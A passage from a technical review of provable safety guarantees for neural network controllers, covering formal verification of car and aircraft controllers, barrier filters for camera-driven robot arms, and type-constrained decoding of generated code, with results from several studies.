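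Although the general problem is undecidable, a proof is still possible for a particular machine. Checking a single step is enough to prove that a given safe region is forward invariant, but finding such a region is difficult.

### VerSAILLE: a safe set first, then the network

Control engineers have already found such regions for many machines. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse this work for neural networks in a method called VerSAILLE:

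1. Write down the machine's equations and, for every state, a set of allowed commands. Then prove that any controller that always chooses from this set keeps the machine safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can describe both continuous motion and the separate decisions of a controller, and a program called KeYmaera X checks it.
2. Turn the set into a formula that relates each state to its allowed commands. An existing tool does this automatically.
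3. Use a verifier to check that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant region.

Their running example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. For a gap p, closing speed v and maximum braking B, the invariant region contains the states where p is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2B). The car may always brake fully, and it may coast if the gap will still exceed the stopping distance at the next decision, T seconds later. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1, the stopping distance is 10 metres and the gap shrinks by 1 metre between decisions. The car may coast at a gap of 12 metres but must brake at 10.5.

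The network's part of the proof covers only a single pass through the network, so no errors build up over time. But the formula contains v², and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curves with straight pieces, which an ordinary verifier can check. The approximation can produce false alarms, so an exact solver checks each apparent counterexample. The solver can manage this because the network is linear around each counterexample, which leaves only a few variables.

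The guarantee has this form:

- A: the equations and measurements are correct, the controller decides at least once every T seconds, the machine starts in the invariant region and stays within the range of values that the verifier covered, and the running network matches the verified one.
- X: all states in the invariant region within that range.
- P: the machine never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

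#### Cars, aircraft and an airship

For the car, Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 neurons. The verifier found unsafe commands for about 3% of the network's inputs, and simulations confirmed that some of these commands led to crashes. The researchers then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the network was provably safe except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake can take over.

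They also tried four tools that follow the closed loop step by step. Three couldn't prove anything in any configuration. The fourth took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, starting from 0.009% of the states that VerSAILLE covered. VerSAILLE took 124 seconds, and its proof covers driving for any length of time. The comparison slightly favors VerSAILLE, because the 124 seconds don't include proving the set of safe commands. Someone has to do that proof once for each kind of machine, and the step-by-step tools don't need it.

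In the largest study, Teuber and colleagues examined networks that issue advisories to pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network had six layers of 45 neurons. They considered the case where the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advisory "clear of conflict". The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and unsafe for the other six previous advisories. In one counterexample, the network issued an advisory to climb and then reversed it, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, there were counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend" too.

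The third study is a good argument for verification over testing. A network learned to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in random wind and didn't crash once in a test of 30,000 steps. But the verifier found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. These commands lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified were the aircraft networks, which have 270 ReLU neurons each. That size is enough for some controllers, but networks that process camera images need far more neurons.

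### A highway controller that passed its tests

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a public challenge in which a network drives a car on a highway. It covers a single lane and mainly the case where the network's car is behind another.

Unlike in the earlier example, the car in front may brake at any time, and possibly harder than the car behind can. At 30 metres per second, a front car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 56 metres, while a rear car that brakes at 5 needs about 90. The rear car must therefore keep a gap of at least 34 metres, plus an allowance for its reaction time. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller following such a rule never causes a collision. The proof assumes that the rear car reacts within a known time, can always brake with a known minimum strength,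 and starts where a crash is still avoidable.

They then trained a network in the challenge's simulator, where it performed flawlessly. The verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs for which the network gave unsafe commands. They ran 1,000 more simulations in which the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its minimum braking power. The network's car crashed in 996 of them, although it could have avoided a crash from every starting state. Its training had rarely included hard braking.

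Two kinds of filter, both based on the proved rule, reduced the crashes to zero. One replaces an unsafe command with braking, and the other picks the allowed command that the network rates highest.

Prebet and colleagues also trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops and always gave it full braking power. It never crashed in 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked, but it failed verification. The table includes simulations started from one example in each unsafe region.

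| | Original network | Network trained with emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random simulations with a braking front car | 996 | 0 |
| Unsafe regions found by the verifier | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, normal front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The last two rows show that most of the new network's unsafe commands could lead to crashes in the simulator, even though 1,000 random tests had found none. These figures are not crash rates, because the verifier selected starting states where the network gives unsafe commands.

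#### When the model and the simulator disagree

Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator did not match the challenge's written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's original setting, the command lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. They had to change this setting before the proof could apply. The simulator also always gave the car full braking power, while the specification allows for less.

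In simulations of the new network, the car sometimes crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof had shown to be safe. This happened in 181 cases with a normal front car and 40 with a braking one. The simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and these crashes disappeared when it used shorter ones. But in almost all of these cases, the network's own commands still led to a crash.

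Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledge that the specification can be wrong and the simulator correct. Verification can't settle which is wrong, because it compares a network with a model. The proof and the simulator could match perfectly and still be wrong about how well a real car brakes on a wet road.

### Learning the proof together with the controller

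VerSAILLE needs a region that someone has already proved safe. If none is available, a second network can learn a *certificate*, a function of the state that proves safety if it satisfies certain conditions everywhere. Barrier functions are one example. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, learn certificates for machines with random disturbances, which should reach a goal without first entering an unsafe region. Their certificate V must satisfy four conditions:

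- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Everywhere else outside the goal, V decreases on average as the machine moves.

V starts at 1 or below and tends to fall, so it is unlikely to climb to β. The chance of reaching the goal safely is at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% for β = 20.

#### Hard guarantees in up to five dimensions

To make sure the conditions hold everywhere, Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute interval bounds for V and its average change in each. Ordinary training objectives cover only sampled inputs, but theirs adds up the worst possible violations in all cells. The program splits cells where violations remain. Once the total reaches zero, every condition holds at every point.

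The number of cells limits the method. On a family of test systems that differ only in the number of state variables, it needed 607 cells for two variables, 7,319 for three, 61,228 for four and 342,208 for five. Computing time rose from 14 seconds to almost 32 hours. An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables.

These results concern systems whose behaviour was already fixed, but Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems with two or three variables. The most realistic was a simplified model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to change from near-hovering to forward flight. Training took about 23 hours. All four controllers are proven to reach the goal safely with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee is hard in the sense that the conditions on V hold without exception, but P is still a probability because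 the disturbances are random.

#### Probabilistic guarantees in ten dimensions

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at randomly sampled states. They use linear programming to adjust only the last layer of the certificate network until the conditions hold at every sampled state. This took 94 seconds for a system with ten variables and a million samples. The theorem then guarantees, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, that a new state sampled the same way has at most a 0.013% chance of violating the conditions.

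This introduces a second probability, which comes from the checking rather than the disturbances. The calculated chance of success is above 99.99%, but it applies only if the conditions also hold in the unchecked remainder. That remainder can be wide even at 0.013%. In an evenly sampled ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with sides 41% as long takes up only 0.013% of the volume. A machine could easily pass through such a region, and the theorem doesn't locate it.

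Even ten variables is not many for a robot. An arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, and obstacles add more.

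## When sensors or models are wrong: constraint layers on robots that act from camera images

A robot that acts from camera images has far more than ten variables. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and no certificate method comes close to covering every possible image. A constraint layer avoids this because it works on the network's output, whatever the input was. But a layer that keeps an arm away from a bottle needs the bottle's position, which on these robots also has to come from the images.

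Robots that act from camera images increasingly use *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a short sequence of movements for the robot's gripper. VLAs can handle many objects and instructions, but nothing in their training guarantees that they avoid collisions. The main experiments with robot arms in this field use π0.5, a VLA made by Physical Intelligence.

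### AEGIS: turning an image into a barrier condition

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier filter to existing VLAs without retraining them. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector draws a box around that object in the image.
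3. Depth sensors supply a distance for each pixel in the box, which turns the pixels into points in space. To remove stray points, the program discards the 20% that are farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains these points. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the gripper.
5. The barrier function h is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. As long as h is positive, the plane separates the two. Twenty times a second, a quadratic program finds the command nearest to the VLA's that satisfies the barrier condition.

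The first four steps run once, at the start of an episode. The correction in the last step takes only 0.36 milliseconds.

The guarantee has this form:

- A: the system has picked the right object, the two ellipsoids enclose the whole obstacle and the whole gripper, the obstacle stays where it is, the gripper starts clear of it and moves as commanded.
- X: all outputs of the VLA.
- P: the gripper does not touch that obstacle.

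P leaves out the rest of the arm and every other object on the table. The third step can also break the enclosure assumption. On a wine bottle, the points farthest from the centre may include the top of the neck, and an ellipsoid around the other points may not reach it.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark based on 16 tasks from the existing LIBERO benchmark. They placed everyday objects either near the target (level I) or across the arm's path (level II), and ran 50 episodes for each task and level. When the gripper could move but not rotate, π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7% of episodes without the filter and 77.9% with it. When the gripper could also rotate, the figures were 17.1% and 68.9%. The filter also raised task success, from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation and from 57.8% to 67.5% with rotation. One reason is that the unfiltered policy often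 knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the target.

Hu and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real Franka arm. The unfiltered VLA hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them. The paper presents these runs on video and gives no counts, so they show that AEGIS can run on real hardware but not how often it fails there.

### Four successors

AEGIS checks only the next movement, so it may turn the gripper away late and sharply. This can leave the arm in a position that the VLA never encountered in training, and Hu and colleagues observed that it often fails to recover. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) moves the correction into the process that generates the movements. π0.5 starts with random numbers and turns them into ten movements over ten rounds. After each round, the program predicts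 the gripper's path and checks the barrier condition at all ten points. If the path violates the condition, the program makes the smallest change to the whole sequence that satisfies the condition, and the network continues from the result. On tasks with several stages, this method succeeded in 76.75% of episodes, compared with 43.75% for AEGIS.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed to keep up with moving obstacles. Querying a separate vision-language model at every step would take too long, but the researchers found that a single attention head in π0.5 reliably indicates which object the policy is heading for. The filter tracks all movable objects, exempts the indicated one and treats the others as obstacles. If the head does not clearly indicate one object, the filter exempts none. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds and running the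 whole filter takes 49, just within the 50 available per step.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the one-time identification from AEGIS but places five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm. Every fifth step, the program uses the camera image to estimate how far the hazard has moved and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match.

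*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a constraint that covers all mapped obstacles rather than a single hazard. A program divides the space around the robot into small cells and marks those that contain something. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. This function serves as h for hundreds of points spread over the arm. To cover the surface between these points, the program enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of the points. When the gripper picks something up, the program adds points on the held object. The program also removes the target from the map, because the robot has to touch it.

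The table gives results for stationary obstacles on SafeLIBERO, as percentages of episodes. In all four studies, π0.5 without a filter avoided collisions in 17% to 23% of episodes.

| Study | Protected parts | Obstacle data | Collisions avoided by AEGIS | Collisions avoided by the new method | Tasks completed with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | gripper | exact positions | 77.9 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
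| Park and colleagues | gripper | simulated cameras | 79.2 (imitation) | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | gripper, wrist, forearm | simulated cameras | 69.3 | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | whole arm and held object | simulated sensors | 73.0 | 91.2 | 55.5 |

Comparisons make more sense within rows than between them, because the studies count collisions differently. Agarwal and Raghunathan count any episode in which the hazard moves by more than a millimetre, while Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts in which the visible shapes never overlap. Even the first row's comparison is uneven, because the AEGIS figure comes from Hu and colleagues' published results, where AEGIS had to locate the obstacles from images, while the new method received exact positions from the simulator. The new method's lead of five percentage points in collision avoidance may therefore come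 from better data, though its large gain on long tasks is harder to explain that way.

Park and colleagues compared their method with an imitation of AEGIS that received the obstacle's exact outline at the start. The imitation did better with stationary obstacles, but when the obstacles moved, it collided in 71% of episodes, compared with 27% for their method.

The last row shows that a stricter filter can reduce the number of tasks completed. AEGIS completed 68.1% of the tasks in the same study, 12.6 percentage points more than the new method. But many of AEGIS's successes involved a collision. If only collision-free successes count, the two are about equal, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for the new method.

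### Where the remaining collisions come from

If the quadratic program has a solution, the corrected command satisfies the barrier condition up to rounding. Yet none of the filters prevents all collisions. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to wrongly identified obstacles, wrong positions, ellipsoids that are too small and unprotected parts of the arm, but they don't measure how much each contributes. The later studies let us separate some of these causes.

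Naming the wrong object seems to matter little on SafeLIBERO. Agarwal and Raghunathan found that the vision-language model chose the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes, and that giving the detector the correct name didn't change the overall collision rate. Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS and specified which object was the hazard, but the robot still collided in 27% of episodes. Identification could be a bigger problem in a kitchen, which contains many more objects than a SafeLIBERO scene.

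Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured the effect of errors in position and shape, in a test where the hazard moved 30 centimetres from its starting point. The arm disturbed the hazard in 46.0% of episodes without a filter, in 30.3% when the filter kept using the starting position, and in 22.4% when the filter tracked the hazard. With the exact shape and true motion from the simulator, the rate was still 18.4%, so perfect sensing would have prevented less than a fifth of the collisions that remained with tracking.

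Agarwal and Raghunathan list several gaps between the theorem and the program, though they don't attribute the remaining 18.4% to particular causes. The program holds each command for a whole step and leaves the hazard's speed out of the barrier condition. It only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move, because a separate controller decides which joints carry out a movement of the gripper. If no command satisfies all the conditions, the program executes the VLA's original command, whereas the filter by Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop. The robot is therefore unprotected in the most difficult situations. Some of the 18.4% may also be harmless, since the count includes very small disturbances. With the filter on, across all six types of hazard motion, the simulator recorded actual contact in only about half of the episodes counted as collisions.

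Covering more of the arm reduces collisions. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, the collision rate was 31.3% when the filter protected only the gripper and 25.2% with all five ellipsoids. Accounting for the held object made a larger difference in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests. Their method avoided collisions in 76.7% of episodes without the extra points and 91.2% with them. This is plausible because half of the scenes have an obstacle on the path where the gripper carries an object.

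English and colleagues took positions from the simulator, which ruled out measurement errors, but 17% of episodes still had a collision. They point to the unprotected arm and the simplified shapes as possible causes. On one task, their method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. They suspect this is because the ellipsoid underestimates the clearance that some objects need. Their distance formula also usually overestimates the gap to an obstacle, because it measures from the point where the line between the two centres leaves the gripper's ellipsoid, and another point on the ellipsoid is usually closer. With their gripper dimensions, an obstacle centred 10 centimetres away along both the short and the long axis is 5.9 centimetres from the ellipsoid, but the formula gives 6.6. This error uses up most of their one-centimetre safety margin.

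Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons for their remaining collisions. The sensors never detect some obstacles, and a held object can slip in the gripper, so that the points no longer match its position. The simulator also gives objects invisible collision shapes that can be larger than the visible ones. When the arm touches such a shape, it no longer follows the commanded speed, and the resulting error can push it into the visible object. These invisible shapes exist only in the simulator, but a real robot also stops following its commands accurately once it pushes against something.

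Tests on real robots remain small. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested their filter on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it (p = 0.01 if the episodes are independent), and completed its task in 13 episodes without the filter and 11 with it. Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter on a Franka FR3 arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, the arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. They don't report a collision rate for the real arm.

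### SafeDec: full compliance when the map is given

The results are very different when the robot doesn't have to find the hazards itself. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that drive through simulated homes to find objects. At each step, the network assigns a probability to each of a small number of actions, such as moving forward or turning. SafeDec predicts where each action would take the robot and sets the action's probability to zero if the result would break a rule. Language models use the same technique, constrained decoding, to produce text in a required format. A program can check the format from the text alone, but SafeDec needs a model of the robot's motion to check its rules.

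The rules are formulas in Signal Temporal Logic, which describes how measured quantities may change over time. They can depend on the past, unlike a fixed forbidden region. One rule bars the robot from a region until it has visited another, and a second bars it from re-entering a region it has left. The logic can also express deadlines, as *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) explains, but SafeDec covers only rules about what must never happen.

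The guarantee has this form:

- A: engineers have specified the regions correctly, the robot has its exact position, the motion model predicts the next position correctly, and at least one action breaks no rule.
- X: all probabilities that the network can output.
- P: the robot's path satisfies the rule.

Kapoor and colleagues tested three navigation networks, with 200 episodes per setting. The networks followed the rules in 71% to 84% of episodes on their own and in 100% with SafeDec. Task success fell by 1 to 10 percentage points. A softer version makes rule-breaking actions less likely but still possible. It lowered task success by at most 6.5 points, but compliance was only 83% to 96%. When the researchers added random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree to each step, compliance dropped slightly.

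The full compliance is real, but it depends on a simulator that provides the robot's position and on regions someone drew on a map. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that a guarantee of this kind "remains relative to the encoded constraint and interface". A robot arm with a VLA has to obtain its constraint from the camera images, which is most of the difficulty.

### What a wrong distance does, and what a margin costs

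Suppose a barrier condition with α = 2 per second limits how fast a gripper may approach an obstacle. The measured distance is 0.20 metres, but the true distance is 0.10. The filter permits 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 metres per second, twice what the true distance allows. If the measurement stays 0.10 metres too high, the filter still permits 0.2 metres per second at contact. A gripper that always moves at the maximum permitted speed hits the obstacle after 0.35 seconds, although every command satisfied the inequality.

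The type of error matters as much as its size. If the sensor doubled every distance, the gripper would behave as if α were 4. The permitted speed would also start at 0.4 metres per second, but it would fall to zero at the true surface, which the gripper would never reach.

The standard remedy for a constant offset is a margin. If the measurement is never more than 0.10 metres too high, the filter can subtract 0.10 metres from every measured distance. In the example, it then permits a speed of 0.2 metres per second, and the gripper no longer hits the obstacle. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) develops this idea for general barrier conditions. The required margin can grow with the size of the command, which makes the inequality nonlinear, but the problem remains convex and a standard solver can handle it.

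A safety margin reduces the space in which the gripper can move. With a margin of 10 centimetres, the gripper stays at least that far from obstacles even when the measurement is exactly right. Between two obstacles 30 centimetres apart, this leaves 10 centimetres, which is too narrow for the ellipsoid around the gripper in AEGIS, since that is 12 centimetres wide at its narrowest. The robot also can't pick up anything within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, which could rule out many of the level I scenes in SafeLIBERO.

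A smaller margin needs a smaller error bound, which is hard to obtain for a neural network that interprets images. The 2020 paper's bound on the worst-case error depends on how densely the training data cover a situation, so it is weakest for unfamiliar scenes. Agarwal and Raghunathan's estimates of the hazard's centre had a median error of 2.1 centimetres, but a margin has to cover the largest error. In a separate test, shifting the ellipsoid by 2.5 centimetres preserved 92% of the filter's benefit, and shifting it by 5 centimetres preserved 73%. Small errors therefore seem tolerable in practice, but average collision rates do not provide a guarantee.

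Moving obstacles require an additional margin for delay. Wilkinson and colleagues update their map of the surroundings 40 times a second, and an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second travels 2.5 centimetres between updates. They acknowledge that a fast obstacle can require the arm to dodge faster than its motors allow, in which case no margin in the measurement is enough. A margin also doesn't help with an object that the system has missed, because there is no measured distance to subtract it from.

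### Hazards that have no shape

Suppose someone asks a robot for a glass of water, and two identical bottles stand on the table, one containing water and the other a clear cleaning fluid. The robot picks up the cleaning fluid, avoids every obstacle and fills the glass without spilling, keeping all torques, speeds and distances within their limits. The same motion would be harmless if the bottles' contents were swapped, so constraints on positions and speeds alone cannot rule out the harmful pour without also ruling out the harmless one.

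VLAs often confuse similar objects. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLAs on collision-free demonstrations. The models often made a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike. The researchers conclude that "physical safety alone is insufficient without high semantic fidelity".

They also tested whether two models built for reasoning about robot tasks would refuse dangerous instructions. One refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. The other refused 56%, 72% and 36% of the same three types. These figures cover only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused every instruction would score 100%.

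Language models that plan a robot's actions have a similar weakness. In the benchmark *SPOC* (2026), they often failed completely when a safety requirement was only implied, and they struggled even when the instructions stated it. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored 28% for compliance. Newer models would probably do better.

One response is to translate such requirements into formulas that a program can check. *STeP* (2026) does this with Signal Temporal Logic, for instance for requirements that apply when an object is fragile. In simulation, its robot completed the task and met every stated requirement in 80% of episodes, compared with 14% for a vision-language-action model (VLA) on its own. The formulas cover only stated requirements, and people rarely mention obvious ones, such as that a glass of water must not contain cleaning fluid.

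Ordinary constraints could handle some of these hazards if the robot could measure the right quantity. If a sensor could reliably identify a bottle's contents, the robot could enforce "pour only water" with a single check before tilting the bottle. A camera can't distinguish water from another clear liquid.

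## Generated code: rules that can be enforced token by token

Software that checks a program can read all of its text. Constrained decoding, which SafeDec used to keep robots out of forbidden regions, can therefore enforce the rules of a programming language exactly while a language model is still writing the code.

### Writing and checking one token at a time

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are short strings such as `let`, `num` or a single bracket. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program stops when it draws a special end token. This procedure does not prevent invalid code.

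Constrained decoding adds a check before each token becomes part of the text. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, use this loop:

1. Draw a token from the model's probabilities.
2. If some valid program begins with the text so far plus this token, append the token.
3. If the token marks the end, accept it only if the text is already a valid program.
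4. If the token fails these checks, set its probability to zero, rescale the others so that they add up to 1, and draw again.

The loop always finds a token, because the text so far is the beginning of some valid program and the vocabulary contains every common character, so the next character of that program is available. An ordinary compiler can't perform step 2, because it checks complete programs and would report an error for almost any unfinished one. Constrained decoding therefore needs a separate checker that tests whether unfinished code is the beginning of a valid program.

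Suppose a model is writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, and has reached this point:

`let n: number = "abc".`

The variable `n` must be a number, but `"abc"` is a string, so the rest of the line has to get a number from that string. Suppose the model gives `size` a probability of 50%, `length` 30% and `toUpperCase` 20%. Strings in TypeScript have no `size`, so the decoder removes it, and the other two rise to 60% and 40%. `length` gives the number 3. `toUpperCase()` gives another string, but the decoder permits it because the line can still continue with `.length`. The decoder blocks a semicolon directly after `toUpperCase()`, since that would leave `n` with a string.

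The checker finds such detours by searching a graph in which types are points and operations are arrows. For example, `.length` is an arrow from string to number. `.toUpperCase` is an arrow from string to a function, and calling that function leads back to string. The checker accepts the token if the search reaches the required type.

At each step, the permitted tokens form a feasible set, and the decoder can't produce anything outside it, just as a constraint layer can't produce a forbidden torque. The check also resembles the braking check for robot arms, since it permits a token only if a valid continuation exists. But the arm stores its braking motion and carries it out when a check fails. The decoder establishes only that a valid ending exists, and the model still has to write one. The guarantee therefore has this form:

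- A: the checker applies the rules correctly, and the model reaches the end of the program before the time or token limit.
- X: all prompts, and all probabilities that the model can output.
- P: the finished program satisfies the rules.

### Grammar

The weakest rules come from a language's *grammar*, which describes how symbols may fit together. For example, every opening bracket needs a closing one. Model providers already offer constrained decoding for JSON, a common data format.

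A grammar doesn't cover meaning. It accepts `"abc".size`, because it requires only some name after the dot. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) enforced the grammar of a small programming language, and a model produced a sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. Grammar violations also account for few of the errors in ordinary code. In the tests by Mündler and colleagues, they made up 6% of compile errors, and the other 94% were type errors.

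Simple data formats benefit more. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks in TOML, a configuration file format, with ten runs of each task. It compared the full grammar with several reduced versions. One reduced version banned the optional space before an equals sign, so it allowed `port= 80` but not `port = 80`, which means the same thing. The table shows how many documents exactly matched the reference solution.

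| Model (billions of parameters) | No constraints | Full grammar | No space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2) | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The full grammar helped the smallest model a lot but didn't help the largest, which made almost no grammar mistakes. Without constraints, 102 of Qwen2.5's 1,000 documents were invalid, 66 of them because they defined the same key in conflicting ways, which the grammar doesn't forbid. With the full grammar, 66 documents were still invalid, all because of such conflicts.

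Banning the space before an equals sign made the largest model run out of time or tokens on 97% of its attempts. Banning comments, or a shorthand for nested keys, made no noticeable difference. The likely reason is that models nearly always write that space but seldom need comments in such files.

### Types

To enforce types as well, Mündler and colleagues wrote a checker for a large part of TypeScript. It tracks every variable in scope, its type, and the type that each unfinished expression must have. In one test, a model had written `parseInt(num` and was about to add a comma, but `parseInt` needs a string and `num` was a number. The decoder blocked the comma, and the model wrote `.toString()` instead. In another test, a function's loop could finish without returning a value. The decoder didn't let the function end there, and the model added a correct `return 1;`.

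The tests used six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. When the models wrote programs from a description or translated them from Python, type constraints removed 75% of compile errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect grammar check would have removed 9% on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for writing code and 5.0% for translating it. For Qwen2.5, compile errors on HumanEval fell from 17 to 2 in 636 attempts, while the share of correct programs rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The relative gain was larger, at 37%, for repairing programs that didn't compile.

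The median time per program rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The increase was limited because the decoder checks only the tokens it draws, and even with the smallest model the first token drawn passed 99.4% of the time. When the decoder instead checked the whole vocabulary at every step, no task finished within five minutes.

The checker has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with about 427,000 in the official TypeScript compiler, so it can't handle the whole language. To compensate, the researchers kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the failures under constraints. Since a program that doesn't compile is already useless, the constraints couldn't make the results worse. The experiment shows that constraints work well for a second attempt, but it doesn't show what happens when they are always applied.

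### When the checker rejects valid code

Biagiola and colleagues ran that second experiment with the same checker and the same six models. They compared constrained and unconstrained decoding across 24 combinations of model, task collection and degree of randomness. Unconstrained decoding produced significantly more correct programs in 22 of them, with no significant difference in the other two. The table gives percentages for HumanEval at the lowest randomness, averaged over ten runs.

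| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained | Hit a limit, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 6.0 |
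| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 4.4 |

The last column shows how often generation hit the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, which almost never happened without constraints. These cases explain only part of the drop in correct programs. For Qwen2.5, the share fell by ten percentage points, but only 3.5% of attempts hit a limit. Some attempts crashed the checker, and others produced programs that compiled but were wrong.

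One task was to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without constraints, the smallest model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker doesn't support calling a function before its definition. With constraints, the decoder accepted `is`, the beginning of several built-in names, and then blocked `Palindrome`. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in test for invalid numbers, and later wrote the palindrome test in a helper function that nothing called. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

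Such cases are common. Of 4,231 programs that this model wrote without constraints and that compiled, the checker rejected 982, or 23%.

Biagiola and colleagues explain the results with three sets of programs: those the language allows, those the checker allows, and those the model is likely to write. A checker is *sound* if it allows only valid programs and *complete* if it allows all of them. The guarantee depends on soundness. An incomplete checker causes problems when the model often writes valid programs that the checker rejects, but it can be harmless if the model rarely writes them, which would explain why banning comments in TOML did no damage.

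They also trained two models with a reward for programs that pass the checker, to try to change what the models tend to write. On HumanEval, the constrained result for Qwen2.5 rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints. For the smallest model, the gap almost disappeared, but mostly because its unconstrained result fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

The study covers only one type checker, and constraining output with the full TOML grammar didn't make any model's results worse. But when the checker is incomplete, it makes sense to generate code without constraints first and apply them only if the result doesn't compile.

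### How masking distorts the probabilities

Setting the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero is called *masking*. Masking removes invalid programs, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid ones.

Suppose the model reaches the line that tests for palindromes. It starts a function call with `is` 90% of the time and writes out the test the other 10%. After `is`, it picks `Palindrome`, which the checker forbids, 99% of the time and `NaN` 1% of the time. Without constraints, 89.1% of programs would use the forbidden call, 0.9% would use `isNaN`, and 10% would write out the test. If we generated whole programs and threw away the forbidden ones, `isNaN` would appear in 0.9/10.9, or about 8%, of those left.

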